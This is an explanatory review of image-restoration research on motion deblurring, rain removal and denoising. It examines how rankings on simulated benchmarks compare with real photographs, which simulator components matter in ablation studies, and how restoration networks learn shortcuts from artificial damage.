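The simulated pairs that Nah and colleagues made from high-speed video became a standard test called GoPro. Nah and colleagues also used a small benchmark of real blur, known as Köhler after its first author. To make it, a robot held a camera in front of four posters and replayed 12 recorded hand movements, producing 48 blurred pictures. The robot then repeated each movement in small steps and took a sharp picture at every step.

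On GoPro, Nah and colleagues' three-level network scored 29.08 dB and an older method by Sun and colleagues scored 24.64 dB. On Köhler, the gap shrank from 4.44 dB to 1.26 dB. Nah and colleagues compared three versions of their network with two older methods, and the ranking was the same on both datasets except that the two-level and three-level versions swapped places. They trained the network differently for the Köhler test, to match how that dataset's camera recorded brightness.

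Later networks had much closer scores, and their order is less certain. *Rethinking Motion Deblurring Training* (Carbajal, Vitoria and colleagues, 2022) compared the scores of eight networks trained on GoPro on Köhler and on RealBlur, a larger real benchmark. *Real-World Blur Dataset for Learning and Benchmarking Deblurring Algorithms* (Rim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RealBlur, which was made with two cameras viewing the same scene through a beam splitter. One camera recorded the blur with a long exposure while the other simultaneously recorded a sharp picture with a short one.

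The table gives each network's scores in decibels, with its rank among the eight in brackets. DeepDeblur is Nah and colleagues' network, SRN is a network from 2018, and the letters stand for the other six.

| Network | GoPro | Köhler | RealBlur |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 33.01 (1) | 26.57 (2) | 28.70 (1) |
| E | 32.95 (2) | 25.89 (3) | 28.17 (3) |
| D | 32.77 (3) | 25.49 (5) | 27.64 (8) |
| C | 32.04 (4) | 25.62 (4) | 27.76 (7) |
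| B | 31.69 (5) | 24.88 (7) | 27.80 (5) |
| DeepDeblur | 30.74 (6) | 25.28 (6) | 28.06 (4) |
| SRN | 30.72 (7) | 27.18 (1) | 28.56 (2) |
| A | 30.54 (8) | 24.75 (8) | 27.78 (6) |

Network F scores 2.29 dB higher than SRN on GoPro, but only 0.14 dB higher on RealBlur and 0.61 dB lower on Köhler. Carbajal and colleagues concluded that performance on GoPro does not indicate performance on real blurred photographs.

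Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It equals 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two places. For GoPro and Köhler, the squared differences add up to 46, so ρ = 1 − 276/504, or about 0.45. For GoPro and RealBlur, they add up to 68 and ρ is about 0.19.

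Eight networks are too few to establish much, although these correlations look low. With a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.45, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The approximate 95 per cent range runs from −0.4 to 0.9 for the Köhler correlation and from −0.6 to 0.8 for RealBlur. The data are consistent with GoPro being either a useless or a good guide to the ranking on real photographs.

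Removing one network, SRN, raises the Köhler correlation to 0.93 and the RealBlur correlation to 0.39. SRN's first place on Köhler is partly due to the version of GoPro it was trained on. One version averages the stored pixel values directly, and the other first undoes the camera's tone adjustment. Training on the direct version gives better scores on Köhler, and SRN's 27.18 dB came from that version. When Carbajal and colleagues trained SRN on the other version, it scored 26.38 dB on Köhler. That score would put it second, and if its place on GoPro stayed the same, the Köhler correlation with SRN included would rise to 0.60.

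Carbajal and colleagues' table also includes a ninth method, Ana-Syn, which its developers trained on other pictures with simulated blur that was uniform across each image. It had the lowest score on GoPro, 28.01 dB, and the highest on both real benchmarks. Including it would lower the correlations to 0.02 and −0.17, but the comparison would no longer be between networks alone, because Ana-Syn's training data also differs from the others'. Köhler's flat posters also suit a method trained on uniform blur, since no person or car moves separately from the background. Carbajal and colleagues were promoting their own training set, so a weakness in GoPro supported their case.

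Correlations between other test sets give some idea of how much agreement to expect. Köhler and RealBlur correlate at 0.62 for the eight networks, so the order changes even between two sets of real photographs. HIDE is a test set of blurred pictures of people that, like GoPro, comes from high-speed video. *Towards Differential Handling of Various Blur Regions for Accurate Image Deblurring* (2025) lists GoPro and HIDE scores for eight established networks, and these correlate at 0.71. If two simulated sets of the same type correlate only this well, simulation can't be the only reason for a correlation far below 1 between GoPro and a real set. Another reason is that the differences between good networks are small, so any change of pictures can reorder them.

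### Rain and haze

No one can photograph the same street with and without rain at the same moment, so Li, Araujo and colleagues (2019), in *Single Image Deraining*, tested rain-removal models in three ways. They computed PSNR on pictures with simulated rain, asked people to compare the outputs for real photographs, and measured how well object-detection programs worked on pictures from cars and surveillance cameras.

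One network, CGAN, did worst in the simulated test and best with human raters. On 200 pictures with simulated rain streaks it scored 21.86 dB, last among five models and about 4 dB below the untreated pictures. On ten photographs of real rain streaks, 11 raters preferred its output to that of every other model. DDN, which led the simulated test with 29.39 dB, came second. For rain with mist, the order almost reversed:

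| Place | Simulated rain and mist, by PSNR | Real rain and mist, by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN | DID-MDN |
| 2 | JORDER | CGAN |
| 3 | GMM | GMM |
| 4 | DID-MDN | DDN |
| 5 | CGAN | JORDER |

The rank correlation here is −0.8, though with five models even this could be chance. A larger difficulty is that the pictures changed from simulated to real at the same time as the criterion changed from PSNR to human preference. CGAN's developers trained it to produce pictures that a second network could not tell from real ones, so people might have preferred its output on simulated rain as well. Li and colleagues would have needed human ratings of the simulated pictures to separate the effects of the two changes.

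The results were similar for drops of water on a lens or window. DeRaindrop, a network designed for this problem, scored 31.57 dB in the simulated test, 4 dB more than any other method. On six real photographs, raters gave its output the same score as the untreated pictures. They rated GMM, an older method without a neural network, highest. In the simulated test, GMM's output had scored lower than the untreated images.

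In the object-detection test, Li and colleagues measured whether rain removal helps a computer find cars, people and other objects. They marked the objects in about 4,500 real rainy pictures and ran four detection programs on them, before and after treatment by five rain-removal models. Detection got worse in 35 of the 40 comparisons. On pictures from cars, the best detector, YOLO-V3, scored 27.84 out of 100 for accuracy without treatment and between 23.75 and 26.72 with it. The main exception was Faster R-CNN, which improved from 16.52 to 23.42 on the same pictures when the rain-removal model CGAN treated them, but this was still below YOLO-V3's score on the untreated pictures.

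Li and colleagues suggest that the models removed useful detail along with the rain, and they note that an earlier study of haze removal reached the same conclusion about detection. Retraining the detectors on treated pictures might have reduced the harm, but they didn't try it. Their result still matters to anyone planning to use one of these models with an existing detector, because a model can make rain less visible and please human viewers without helping a car's camera system find pedestrians.

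### The limits of real pairs

Researchers choose the scenes in paired real benchmarks partly because they can photograph them twice. Anaya and Barbu used motionless scenes, and so did Cai and colleagues. Cai's team also preferred scenes with plenty of texture, put the camera on a tripod and kept only the central part of each picture, where the lens distorts least. Plötz and Roth marked moving objects by hand and left them out of the test. None of these benchmarks could therefore test a model on a moving subject, such as a child running through a dim living room, which is an ordinary subject for a phone camera.

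The references also need a lot of processing. Plötz and Roth tested their corrections for movement, exposure and light on simulated pairs, for which they knew the true noise-free image. The reference scored 43.14 dB against the true image without the corrections and 53.71 dB with them. The best denoisers score about 47 dB on the raw photographs, so an uncorrected reference would have contained more error than the outputs being compared with it. The corrected reference is accurate enough to compare them. Several statistics of the real pairs closely matched those of the simulated ones, which suggests that the simulation was adequate for this purpose.

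*Blind Motion Deblurring with Pixel-Wise Kernel Estimation via Kernel Prediction Networks* (2023) points out that some of RealBlur's supposedly sharp reference images are themselves blurred. A network then loses points on PSNR when it recovers a sharper picture than the reference. According to the paper, this is the main reason why PSNR on RealBlur does not match what people see. The blurred references also weaken the rank calculation for the eight deblurring networks, because some of the difference between the GoPro and RealBlur results may come from errors in RealBlur.

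A model trained on real pairs can perform poorly on other real pictures. When Carbajal and colleagues trained SRN on RealBlur, it scored 30.99 dB on RealBlur's test pictures but only 26.57 dB on Köhler, where it had scored 27.18 dB after training on GoPro. *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022) similarly reports 26.79 dB on Köhler after training on RealBlur and up to 28.41 dB after training on simulated blur. It attributes the lower score to the limited range of blur in existing real datasets. RealBlur consists of pictures taken in low light with one camera system, and a network can specialise in those conditions just as it can in simulated ones.

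For rain, even the damaged picture may be artificial. In *Toward Real-world Single Image Deraining*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier dataset, RainDS, because its makers sprayed water from sprinklers in front of the camera, which produces streaks that all look alike. Their own dataset, RealRain-1k, comes from 1,120 videos of real rain, most of them filmed from a tripod. Rain usually brightens a pixel and covers it only briefly, so they took each pixel's median value over many frames for the clean picture and its highest value for the rainy one. Using more frames makes the rain heavier. The rainy picture therefore combines real streaks that fell at different moments.

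They made a light-rain and a heavy-rain version of each scene in this way, then trained and tested 13 methods on each version. The best networks did well on both. But MSPFN, which came fourth in light rain with 35.51 dB, fell to tenth in heavy rain with 25.08 dB. The scenes and cameras were the same in both versions, so a ranking from one density of real rain may not apply to another.

### Recent tests

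Simulated tests have remained standard alongside real ones. In February 2025, *Towards Differential Handling of Various Blur Regions for Accurate Image Deblurring* still used GoPro for its main comparison. The best established network it lists had reached 34.06 dB, compared with 29.23 dB for Nah and colleagues' best version in 2016. It also reports tests on RealBlur, which by then had 980 test pairs. In denoising, the 2026 NTIRE contest used only artificial noise, while *RealRestorer* used a benchmark for real-world restoration.

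The same difficulty arises with video. *Generalization of Real World Video Deblurring By Image-to-Image Translation* (2026) describes a "significant domain gap between synthetic and real blur" as a frequent reason existing methods fail on real video. The researchers recorded realistic camera movements with gimbals (motorised camera mounts) and used them to train a model without any real pairs. They report better results than earlier methods on both simulated and real test sets.

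## Experiments that change the simulator

Some denoisers may do poorly on real photographs because networks need real noise to learn from, or because the simulator that made their training data left out something important. Comparing a network's scores on simulated and real pictures can't show which explanation is right, because the two kinds of picture differ in many ways. Several teams have therefore kept the network and the real test the same and changed the simulator that produced the training data. They often do this as an ablation, removing one component of the simulator at a time and recording how much the score falls.

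### From the sensor to the finished picture

Photons release electrons in each pixel of a digital camera's sensor. The number released during an exposure varies by chance even when the scene doesn't change, and this variation is called shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore has a standard deviation of 100, or 1 per cent, while one that collects 100 has a standard deviation of 10, or 10 per cent. The circuits that convert the electrons into a number add read noise, which is about the same size in bright and dark areas.

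The camera also multiplies the signal by a gain g, which rises with the ISO sensitivity setting. An average count of N becomes an intensity of gN, and the variance of the shot noise becomes g²N, or g × gN. With read noise included,

variance = a × intensity + b

where a is the gain and b is the variance of the read noise after amplification. This is the formula that Plötz and Roth used for raw data, with a and b in place of β₁ and β₂. The usual artificial noise, which has the same strength everywhere, corresponds to a = 0.

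The camera then turns the sensor readings into a picture, and most of the steps change the noise. White balance, for example, roughly doubled both the red values and their noise in the Darmstadt photographs. *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising* (Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2018) reversed these steps to turn ordinary internet photographs into imitation sensor readings.

| Camera step | What it does | How to reverse it |
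|---|---|---|
| Gain and white balance | Scales overall brightness, then red and blue separately | Divide by gains typical of the target cameras |
| Demosaicking | Estimates the two colours that the filter over each pixel blocked | Delete two of the three colour values |
| Colour correction | Mixes the three colours to match a standard | Apply the inverse mixture |
| Gamma compression | Raises each value to the power 1/2.2, which brightens dark areas | Raise each value to the power 2.2 |
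| Tone mapping | Increases contrast with an S-shaped curve | Apply the inverse curve |

Brooks and colleagues started with a million photographs from Flickr. They halved each photograph's width and height to remove most of its existing noise and compression marks, undid the camera's processing steps from last to first, and added shot and read noise.

### How much a better simulator helps

Their network scored 48.89 dB on the raw Darmstadt data, and a version tuned for finished pictures scored 40.35 dB on those. The best earlier method, a network called N3Net, scored 47.56 dB and 38.32 dB. Error was 14 to 38 per cent lower across four measures. The ablation results below are in decibels and all use the version tuned for finished pictures.

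| Change | Raw data | Finished pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.88 | 40.35 |
| Tone mapping and gamma not reversed | 48.83 | 40.23 |
| Gain, white balance and colour correction not reversed | 48.55 | 39.70 |
| No camera steps reversed | 48.28 | 39.02 |
| No camera steps reversed, larger network | 48.49 | 39.35 |
| Network not told the noise level | 48.51 | 39.81 |
| Network not told the noise level, Gaussian noise in training | 46.48 | 38.65 |

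The last two rows differ only in the type of noise in the training data. BM3D, a 2007 method that had outperformed most newer methods on these photographs, scored 47.15 dB on the raw data. The network scored below BM3D after training on Gaussian noise and 1.36 dB above it after training on shot and read noise. Both training sets were artificial, so the problem in this case was what the Gaussian simulator left out.

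The camera steps mattered more for finished pictures. Reversing none of them lowered quality by 1.33 dB on finished pictures and 0.60 dB on raw data, whereas switching to Gaussian noise lowered it by 1.16 and 2.03 dB. A network with four times as many channels in each layer took eight times as long to run and recovered only a quarter of the 1.33 dB. Brooks and colleagues rank the noise model slightly above the camera steps overall, but they compared the Gaussian version with the full method, which also had the advantage of being given the noise level.

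They also used the Darmstadt test dataset to choose the noise levels, white balance, colour matrices and overall brightness for their simulator, although they did not train on its photographs. The results therefore show what a simulator can achieve when its designers know which cameras they are imitating. For other cameras, they showed example pictures from a separate collection of raw photographs.

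Phones process pictures more heavily. In *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation*, Jaroensri, Biscarrat and colleagues (2019) photographed 20 to 25 scenes with each of three phones and tried to remove the noise from the phones' JPEG files. A network trained on Gaussian noise removed artificial Gaussian noise well but barely changed the phone pictures. Those from an iPhone 8 scored 32.4 dB before denoising and 32.3 dB after. Noise in the phone pictures forms long grains, which the network apparently treated as part of the scene.

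Making the noise depend on brightness raised the score only to 32.6 dB. The score rose to 35.2 dB when Jaroensri and colleagues also applied a simulation of a phone's image processing to the noisy training pictures, including demosaicking, denoising and post-processing such as JPEG compression. Training with the same simulator gave a gain of 3.9 dB over untreated Pixel XL pictures and 1.4 dB over untreated Galaxy S7 pictures, which were already much cleaner.

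In the ablations, the iPhone score fell to 33.9 dB without demosaicking, 34.0 dB without post-processing and 34.7 dB without the phone's denoising. The method of demosaicking also mattered. In a separate comparison, a method that follows edges led to a score of 33.6 dB, while simply averaging neighbouring pixels led to 31.1 dB, worse than leaving the pictures alone. Even a benchmark of real photographs may simulate the last few processing steps. The finished pictures in the Darmstadt benchmark come from a conversion program that uses simple averaging, so a researcher who tested only on them could not have discovered this problem with averaging.

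### Very dark scenes

Some kinds of sensor noise matter only in very low light. In *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020) trained one type of network on a series of increasingly detailed simulations and, for comparison, on real pairs of short and long exposures. They tested each version on real photographs with exposures 100 to 300 times shorter than those of the references. The table gives the scores in decibels for the shortest and longest of these exposures. Each simulated row keeps the improvements from the rows above it.

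| Training data | 100 times shorter | 300 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise | 36.10 | 30.99 |
| Shot noise added, as a Gaussian approximation | 37.08 | 31.87 |
| Exact Poisson shot noise | 38.31 | 33.37 |
| Read noise with occasional extreme values | 39.10 | 35.69 |
| Random shifts of whole rows | 39.23 | 36.01 |
| Rounding to whole digital steps | 39.27 | 36.30 |
| Real pairs | 38.60 | 36.29 |

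The exact Poisson distribution matters because a pixel in a very dark scene may collect only two or three electrons. Counts this low are whole numbers with a lopsided spread, which a bell curve fits badly. Modelling the extreme values in the read noise mattered even more, adding 2.32 dB in the darkest pictures. The row shifts, which come from how the circuits read the sensor, leave horizontal bands in a picture. With all these components, the simulation matched real pairs in the darkest pictures and beat them by 0.67 dB in the less dark ones.

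Wei and colleagues then photographed ten indoor scenes with a Sony, a Nikon and two Canon cameras, at two levels of darkness. Training on simulated noise gave a higher PSNR than training on real pairs in all eight comparisons, by 0.71 dB on average, but training on real pairs gave a higher structural similarity index for the Nikon. The simpler model with approximate shot noise beat the full simulation in three of the four Canon comparisons.

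The real training pairs all came from a Sony camera, and Wei and colleagues think the network overfitted to that camera's noise. But the simulation's lead averaged 0.84 dB on the Sony and 0.67 dB on the other cameras, and it should have been larger on the others if overfitting were the main reason. Another possible reason is that a simulator can add fresh noise each time the network trains on a picture, while a real pair always contains the same noise. The simulation also had an advantage because Wei and colleagues had measured the noise of all four test cameras, partly by taking pictures in a dark room with the lens cap on. But they report that measurements from the other three cameras worked about as well.

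### Motion blur

*Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* describes two cameras that shared one lens. One took a single 0.1-second exposure while the other took nine sharp pictures of 0.005 seconds each. The researchers could average the nine pictures and compare this artificial blur with real blur from the same moment. They trained the SRN network on various versions of the blur and tested it on 3,360 real blurred pictures.

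Training on real blur gave 32.53 dB, and training on plain averages of nine frames gave 30.12 dB. Undoing the camera's tone curve before averaging raised the second score to 30.90 dB. The researchers then used a program to generate extra frames between the nine, because a fast-moving light otherwise leaves a row of separate spots. This lowered the score to 30.20 dB. Averaging 65 frames instead of nine had removed much of the noise that real blurred pictures contain. With Gaussian noise added, the score rose to 31.77 dB, slightly above the 31.69 dB for the same noise without the extra frames. If the researchers had tested only without noise, they would have concluded that the extra frames were harmful.

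The simulator also omitted saturation. A sensor cannot record light above a certain level, so a street lamp may be far brighter than its pixel value indicates. In a real exposure, the streak from a moving lamp stays white, but averaging sharp frames turns it grey. Brightening saturated areas added only 0.06 dB overall, but 0.19 dB on pictures that contained them. Replacing the Gaussian noise with simulated sensor noise and camera processing raised the score to 32.06 dB. Together, the additions closed about 80 per cent of the gap between plain averages and real blur.

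The researchers also rebuilt the GoPro training set with these additions and tested SRN on RealBlur and on BSD, another set of real blurred pictures. In the first four rows below, each row after the first adds to the one above it. Scores are in decibels.

| Training data | RealBlur | BSD |
|---|---|---|
| GoPro frames, averaged with tone correction | 28.93 | 29.65 |
| Extra frames | 28.92 | 30.09 |
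| Gaussian noise | 29.17 | 31.19 |
| Saturation | 29.95 | 31.41 |
| Noise and processing of the RealBlur camera | 30.32 | 30.48 |
| Real pairs from RealBlur | 30.79 | 29.67 |
| Real pairs from BSD | 28.66 | 33.35 |

Saturation helped most on RealBlur, a dataset of low-light pictures, while noise helped most on BSD. Imitating the RealBlur camera improved the score on RealBlur by 0.37 dB but reduced it on BSD by 0.93 dB, so making a simulation more accurate for one camera can make it less accurate for another. For each test, real pairs from the same dataset worked best, but the version with saturation beat real pairs from the other dataset by more than a decibel.

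Carbajal and colleagues simulated several movements in one picture. They started with photographs in which people, vehicles and animals were already outlined, and gave the background and up to two of these objects their own random blurs. They also simulated saturation around lamps. SRN scored 29.94 dB on RealBlur after training on this data, compared with 28.55 dB after training on the matching version of GoPro. Its score was also about 1 dB higher than after training on pictures with a single uniform blur, but those pictures were made from different photographs, so the separate movements may not explain the whole difference.

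Carbajal and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the training pictures lowered the score in all four comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.65 dB. Two of these used RealBlur, where noise had improved the results of training on GoPro. They added noise almost twice as strong, and they blurred single photographs instead of averaging many frames. Either difference might explain why the results disagree, but the disagreement means that adding noise is not a safe general rule.

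### Breadth instead of accuracy

No one can measure the camera behind a picture that has passed through an old phone, an editing program and several social networks. Wang and colleagues therefore designed the simulator for Real-ESRGAN, their super-resolution model, to cover a wide range of damage without imitating any particular source. The simulator applies blur, resizing, noise and JPEG compression in sequence, then does so again with new random settings.

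In the first round, the blur has a standard deviation of 0.2 to 3 pixels, the noise is either Gaussian or Poisson, and the JPEG quality ranges from 30 to 95 out of 100. Resizing shrinks or enlarges the picture using one of three formulas. The program usually also applies a filter that adds faint false outlines beside sharp edges, as excessive sharpening does. A network trained this way does not need an exact match for a real picture's history of damage, as long as the damage falls within the range.

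The evidence for this approach is weaker than for the noise simulators, because Wang and colleagues present their ablations as example pictures. When trained with only one round of damage, the network left noise on a wall and blur in a wheat field. When trained without false outlines, it strengthened those already present around text. Adding more unusual blur shapes to the training data made little difference to most pictures. Real-ESRGAN did best of seven methods on five of seven picture collections, as measured by an automatic score that needs no reference image, but they warn that such scores do not capture the finer differences people see.

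They also acknowledge that the simulator does not cover all real damage, and that the model may amplify damage it was not trained on. Making the simulated damage more varied may not help much by itself. In Cai and colleagues' tests with a zoom lens, it barely helped, perhaps because the added variety did not include the damage the lens actually caused.

### Training on real data alone

If every simulator leaves something out, developers could try training only on real data. In *RealRestorer*, developers trained an image-editing model on simulated damage, on real damage, or on simulated and then real damage. Training on simulated damage alone led to a peak of 0.122 on a score that combines removing damage with preserving content, and the two-stage version reached 0.146. The model trained only on real damage removed some of the damage but distorted objects, shifted people's bodies and deleted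 natural light sources. The developers attribute this to overfitting, but they give no score for that model.

Results were best when the second stage kept some simulated pictures, two for every eight real ones. Without them, the score fell by only 0.004.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of using real data. The developers had about 88,000 real samples and 1.6 million simulated ones, and no real samples for three of the nine kinds of damage. In the real samples, the damaged pictures were real, but other AI models had generated the clean versions, so some of the distortions may come from those models. The same AI system, Qwen3-VL, also helped select the real training pictures and graded how much damage remained in the test, so part of the improvement from real data could reflect that system's biases.

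Real pairs also tend to come from few cameras. Many denoising researchers train on SIDD, a set of smartphone photographs. In *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) used SIDD's standard training portion, which has 320 pairs from five phones: a Google Pixel, an iPhone 7, a Galaxy S6 Edge, a Nexus 6 and an LG G4. The phones and their sensitivity settings form 34 combinations, each with its own noise pattern, so there are only about nine pairs per combination.

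Kim and colleagues trained a program to imitate these patterns and used it to produce more training data. They measured denoising on SIDD's own benchmark. A good score there can show that the program imitates the noise of those phones well, but it is little evidence about a phone with a different sensor and processing.

In *GS-RealBlur*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a deblurring network performs when the training and test cameras differ. They trained the network, NAFNet, on each of four real datasets and tested it on all four. On RSBlur, the dataset from the two cameras with a shared lens, it scored 33.72 dB after training on RSBlur but only 29.59 to 30.93 dB after training on the others. It scored 32.87 dB after training on GS-Blur, a simulated dataset made by averaging views of 3D models of real scenes along random camera paths. On three of the four tests, training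 on GS-Blur gave better results than training on any real dataset from a different source, though GS-Blur was also much larger, with 156,209 pairs against 33,000 in the largest real dataset.

Chen and colleagues also compared real and simulated blur from the same scenes, which removes some of these differences. Training on real blur gave 27.48 dB on RealBlur, compared with 27.11 dB for simulated blur. This 0.37 dB advantage is much smaller than the drop from training on the wrong real dataset in the RSBlur test.

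### Causes that nobody varied

An ablation can identify a missing cause only if a researcher has thought of the cause and the real test is sensitive to it. Brooks and colleagues set a record on the Darmstadt photographs without simulating the row shifts or the extreme values in read noise, but Wei and colleagues found that both mattered in much darker scenes. The blur researchers still had an unexplained gap of 0.47 dB between their best simulation and real blur, and they suspect that factors they have not identified contribute to it.

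Removing one component at a time can also give the wrong impression of how much each one matters. When Brooks and colleagues left out only the reversal of tone mapping and gamma, the score on finished pictures fell by 0.12 dB. Leaving out only the reversal of gain, white balance and colour correction lowered it by 0.65 dB. Leaving out both lowered it by 1.33 dB, much more than the two separate drops combined. Safety researchers who make invented scenarios more realistic one detail at a time may encounter similar interactions, and they too can test only the details they think of.

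## What restoration networks learn from artificial damage

A network that removes rain from pictures may handle unfamiliar rain better if it was trained on fewer clean pictures. In *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models*, Hu, You and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated rain added to between 8 and 30,000 small pictures, then tested them on rain from a different program. Networks trained on 8 pictures removed the new streaks, but removal almost collapsed with 256 or more. Their study extends *Networks are Slacking Off* (2023), which reported that richer training pictures did not help rain-removal networks generalise. A better simulator may therefore not be enough, because what a network learns also depends on the clean pictures to which the damage is added.

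### Two ways to remove simulated rain

The usual simulator makes a rainy picture I by adding a layer of streaks R to a dry picture B:

I = B + R

During training, the network receives I and estimates B. A program compares the estimate with the true B and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. At least two rules would make that difference small.

One rule the network can learn is to recognise the streaks, much as a denoiser can learn to recognise isolated speckle. If the simulator draws only bright lines of a certain width that tilt by no more than 5 degrees, the network can find those lines, subtract them and copy everything else from the input. But a shorter or more slanted streak doesn't match the lines it learned to find, so the network copies it into the output.

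The other rule is to learn how dry pictures look and output the dry picture that best fits the input. A network that does this can remove streaks of any shape, because dry pictures have no streaks. But it may blur or alter scenery unlike anything in its training set.

A network that learns either rule scores high on a benchmark made with the training simulator. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a rule that works on benchmarks but fails in other conditions.

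*Masked Image Training for Generalizable Deep Image Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a denoiser relies on the content of images or on the noise. The researchers trained a network called SwinIR only on microscope images of stained tissue with Gaussian noise, then gave it an ordinary photograph with Gaussian noise. The network cleaned the photograph, though it should have failed if it depended on knowing its subject matter. They concluded that it works mainly by detecting the noise. This is plausible, but their evidence is an example picture, and tissue images and photographs both contain edges and smooth areas that the network could have learned about.

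### Fewer backgrounds, better rain removal

Hu and colleagues took their backgrounds from four sources: faces, natural photographs, comics and buildings. They cut out patches of 128 by 128 pixels and made training sets that doubled in size from 8 to 1,024 patches, plus one of 30,000. They used different programs to make the training rain and the test rain, although the two look similar to people. The test backgrounds were different pictures from the same source as the training backgrounds.

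For all four sources, networks trained on more backgrounds removed less of the unseen rain. Hu and colleagues think this happens because training favours whichever part of the mixture is simpler. Eight backgrounds are easier to learn than hundreds of varied streaks, so a network trained on eight learns the backgrounds, while one trained on thirty thousand learns the streaks. If this is right, more varied streaks should let a network train on more backgrounds before it fails. They tested this with three ranges of training rain, each with 200 to 300 streaks per picture.

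| Range of rain | Streak width | Streak length | Largest tilt | Backgrounds at which removal failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 30–31 | 5° | About 16 |
| Medium | 5, 7 or 9 | 20–40 | 30° | About 64 |
| Large | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 | 5–60 | 70° | More than 512 |

The prediction held. Competition between rain and background explains this better than the greater chance that a wider range of training rain includes streaks like those in the test. If including similar streaks were enough, networks trained on the large range and 30,000 backgrounds should also have done well, but they failed.

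The part of the explanation about complexity is harder to test. Networks trained on faces got much worse when the number of patches rose from 8 to 16, while those trained on comics or buildings did so only above 32. Hu and colleagues therefore ranked faces as the most complex, followed by natural photographs, comics and buildings. A published measure of structural complexity gave the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. They had no independent measure for comparing rain with backgrounds. Their claim that large-range rain is more complex than 512 patches is based on the same failure point it is supposed to explain.

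Another experiment kept the number of backgrounds at 10,000 and varied their sharpness. SwinIR removed unseen rain best after training on the least sharp pictures. As training continued, the backgrounds in its output became sharper and more of the unseen rain remained. This fits the explanation, since blurry pictures contain less detail to learn. But the network may simply have learned to produce blurry pictures, smearing thin streaks away. Hu and colleagues also had an AI system compare the outputs, but they had tuned it to judge only how much rain was left, so it would not have penalised the blur.

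### A demonstration with curves

They also built a simpler version of the problem, in which a network removes noise from a curve. The clean curve is

y = 10 cos(Oπx / 10), for x from −10 to 10

where O is the number of complete waves in that range. They added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the y values, and trained separate networks on curves with one, four and eight waves. Each network received x and the noisy y for 128 points at a time.

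The network trained on one wave recovered that wave even when the noise was very different. But when the test curve had eight waves, its output still looked like the single wave from training. The network trained on eight waves could follow a new curve and remove the familiar noise, but when the noise had a mean of 10, its output was about 10 units off. The results for the four-wave network fell in between.

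The one-wave and eight-wave networks had mean squared errors of 0.0009 and 0.0472 on the curve and noise they had trained on. Both errors are tiny for a curve that swings between −10 and 10. When the curves stayed the same but the noise had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the errors were 0.35 and 49.77. The usual kind of test would therefore have given little warning of the eight-wave network's failure.

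The demonstration shows that a network's behaviour can switch as the clean signal becomes more complex, but it makes learning the content look better than it would be for pictures. The one-wave network had already learned the curve, so it could ignore the noisy values and calculate the right answer from x alone. Photographs aren't known in advance in this way. A network that hasn't already learned the curve cannot distinguish a curve shifted up by 10 from one that was always 10 higher.

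### Why PSNR can reward doing nothing

Suppose a picture has 100 pixels and streaks make 10 of them brighter by 50 levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One network returns the picture unchanged. Its mean squared error is 10 × 50² / 100 = 250, so its PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255² / 250), or about 24.2 dB. Another network removes every streak but makes the whole picture 20 levels too dark. Its mean squared error is 20² = 400, so its PSNR is about 22.1 dB, roughly 2 dB worse than that of the network that removed nothing.

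To avoid this, Hu and colleagues scored the two parts of the picture separately. The simulator keeps the layer of streaks, so they could mark every pixel where it was brighter than a threshold. They then calculated:

E_R = √(mean of (output − rainy input)²) over the streak pixels

E_B = √(mean of (output − clean background)²) over all other pixels

A higher E_R is meant to show better rain removal, and a lower E_B shows a more faithful background. For the example, the scores are:

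| Output | PSNR | E_R | E_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input returned unchanged | 24.2 dB | 0 | 0 |
| No streaks, but 20 levels too dark | 22.1 dB | 70 | 20 |
| Perfect restoration | Infinite | 50 | 0 |

The unchanged input now gets the worst possible score for rain removal. But the dark picture scores higher on E_R than the perfect one, because E_R measures how far the output is from the rainy input, not whether it is closer to the true rain-free image. Any other damage inside the streaks can also raise E_R.

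This matters for the main result, since training on few backgrounds also damages the picture. Hu and colleagues give these scores for two networks, ResNet and RCDNet, on the unseen test rain:

| Network | Backgrounds | Training rain | E_R | E_B | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 30,000 | Medium | 31.24 | 10.79 | 25.15 |
| ResNet | 64 | Medium | 53.33 | 25.02 | 20.87 |
| ResNet | 256 | Large | 45.64 | 16.51 | 24.30 |
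| RCDNet | 30,000 | Medium | 26.55 | 5.41 | 28.54 |
| RCDNet | 64 | Medium | 45.47 | 14.78 | 25.32 |
| RCDNet | 512 | Large | 37.53 | 7.16 | 29.60 |

When trained on 64 backgrounds instead of 30,000, ResNet changed the streaks much more, but its background error more than doubled. This damage can be roughly separated from rain removal in E_R if it is as large inside the streaks as elsewhere and unrelated to the rain, because the squares of the two parts then add up to E_R². On that assumption, the part of E_R that comes from rain removal is √(53.33² − 25.02²), or about 47, with 64 backgrounds and about 29 with 30,000, so the smaller set still has an advantage, though a reduced one. Because 29 is well above zero, the network trained on 30,000 backgrounds did weaken the unfamiliar streaks, though Hu and colleagues describe it as failing.

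For practical use, the best result came from training RCDNet on 512 backgrounds with large-range rain. This beat the usual training on both PSNR and E_R, with only a slightly worse background. However, Hu and colleagues give no scores for 30,000 backgrounds with large-range rain, so the improvement could come from the more varied rain alone.

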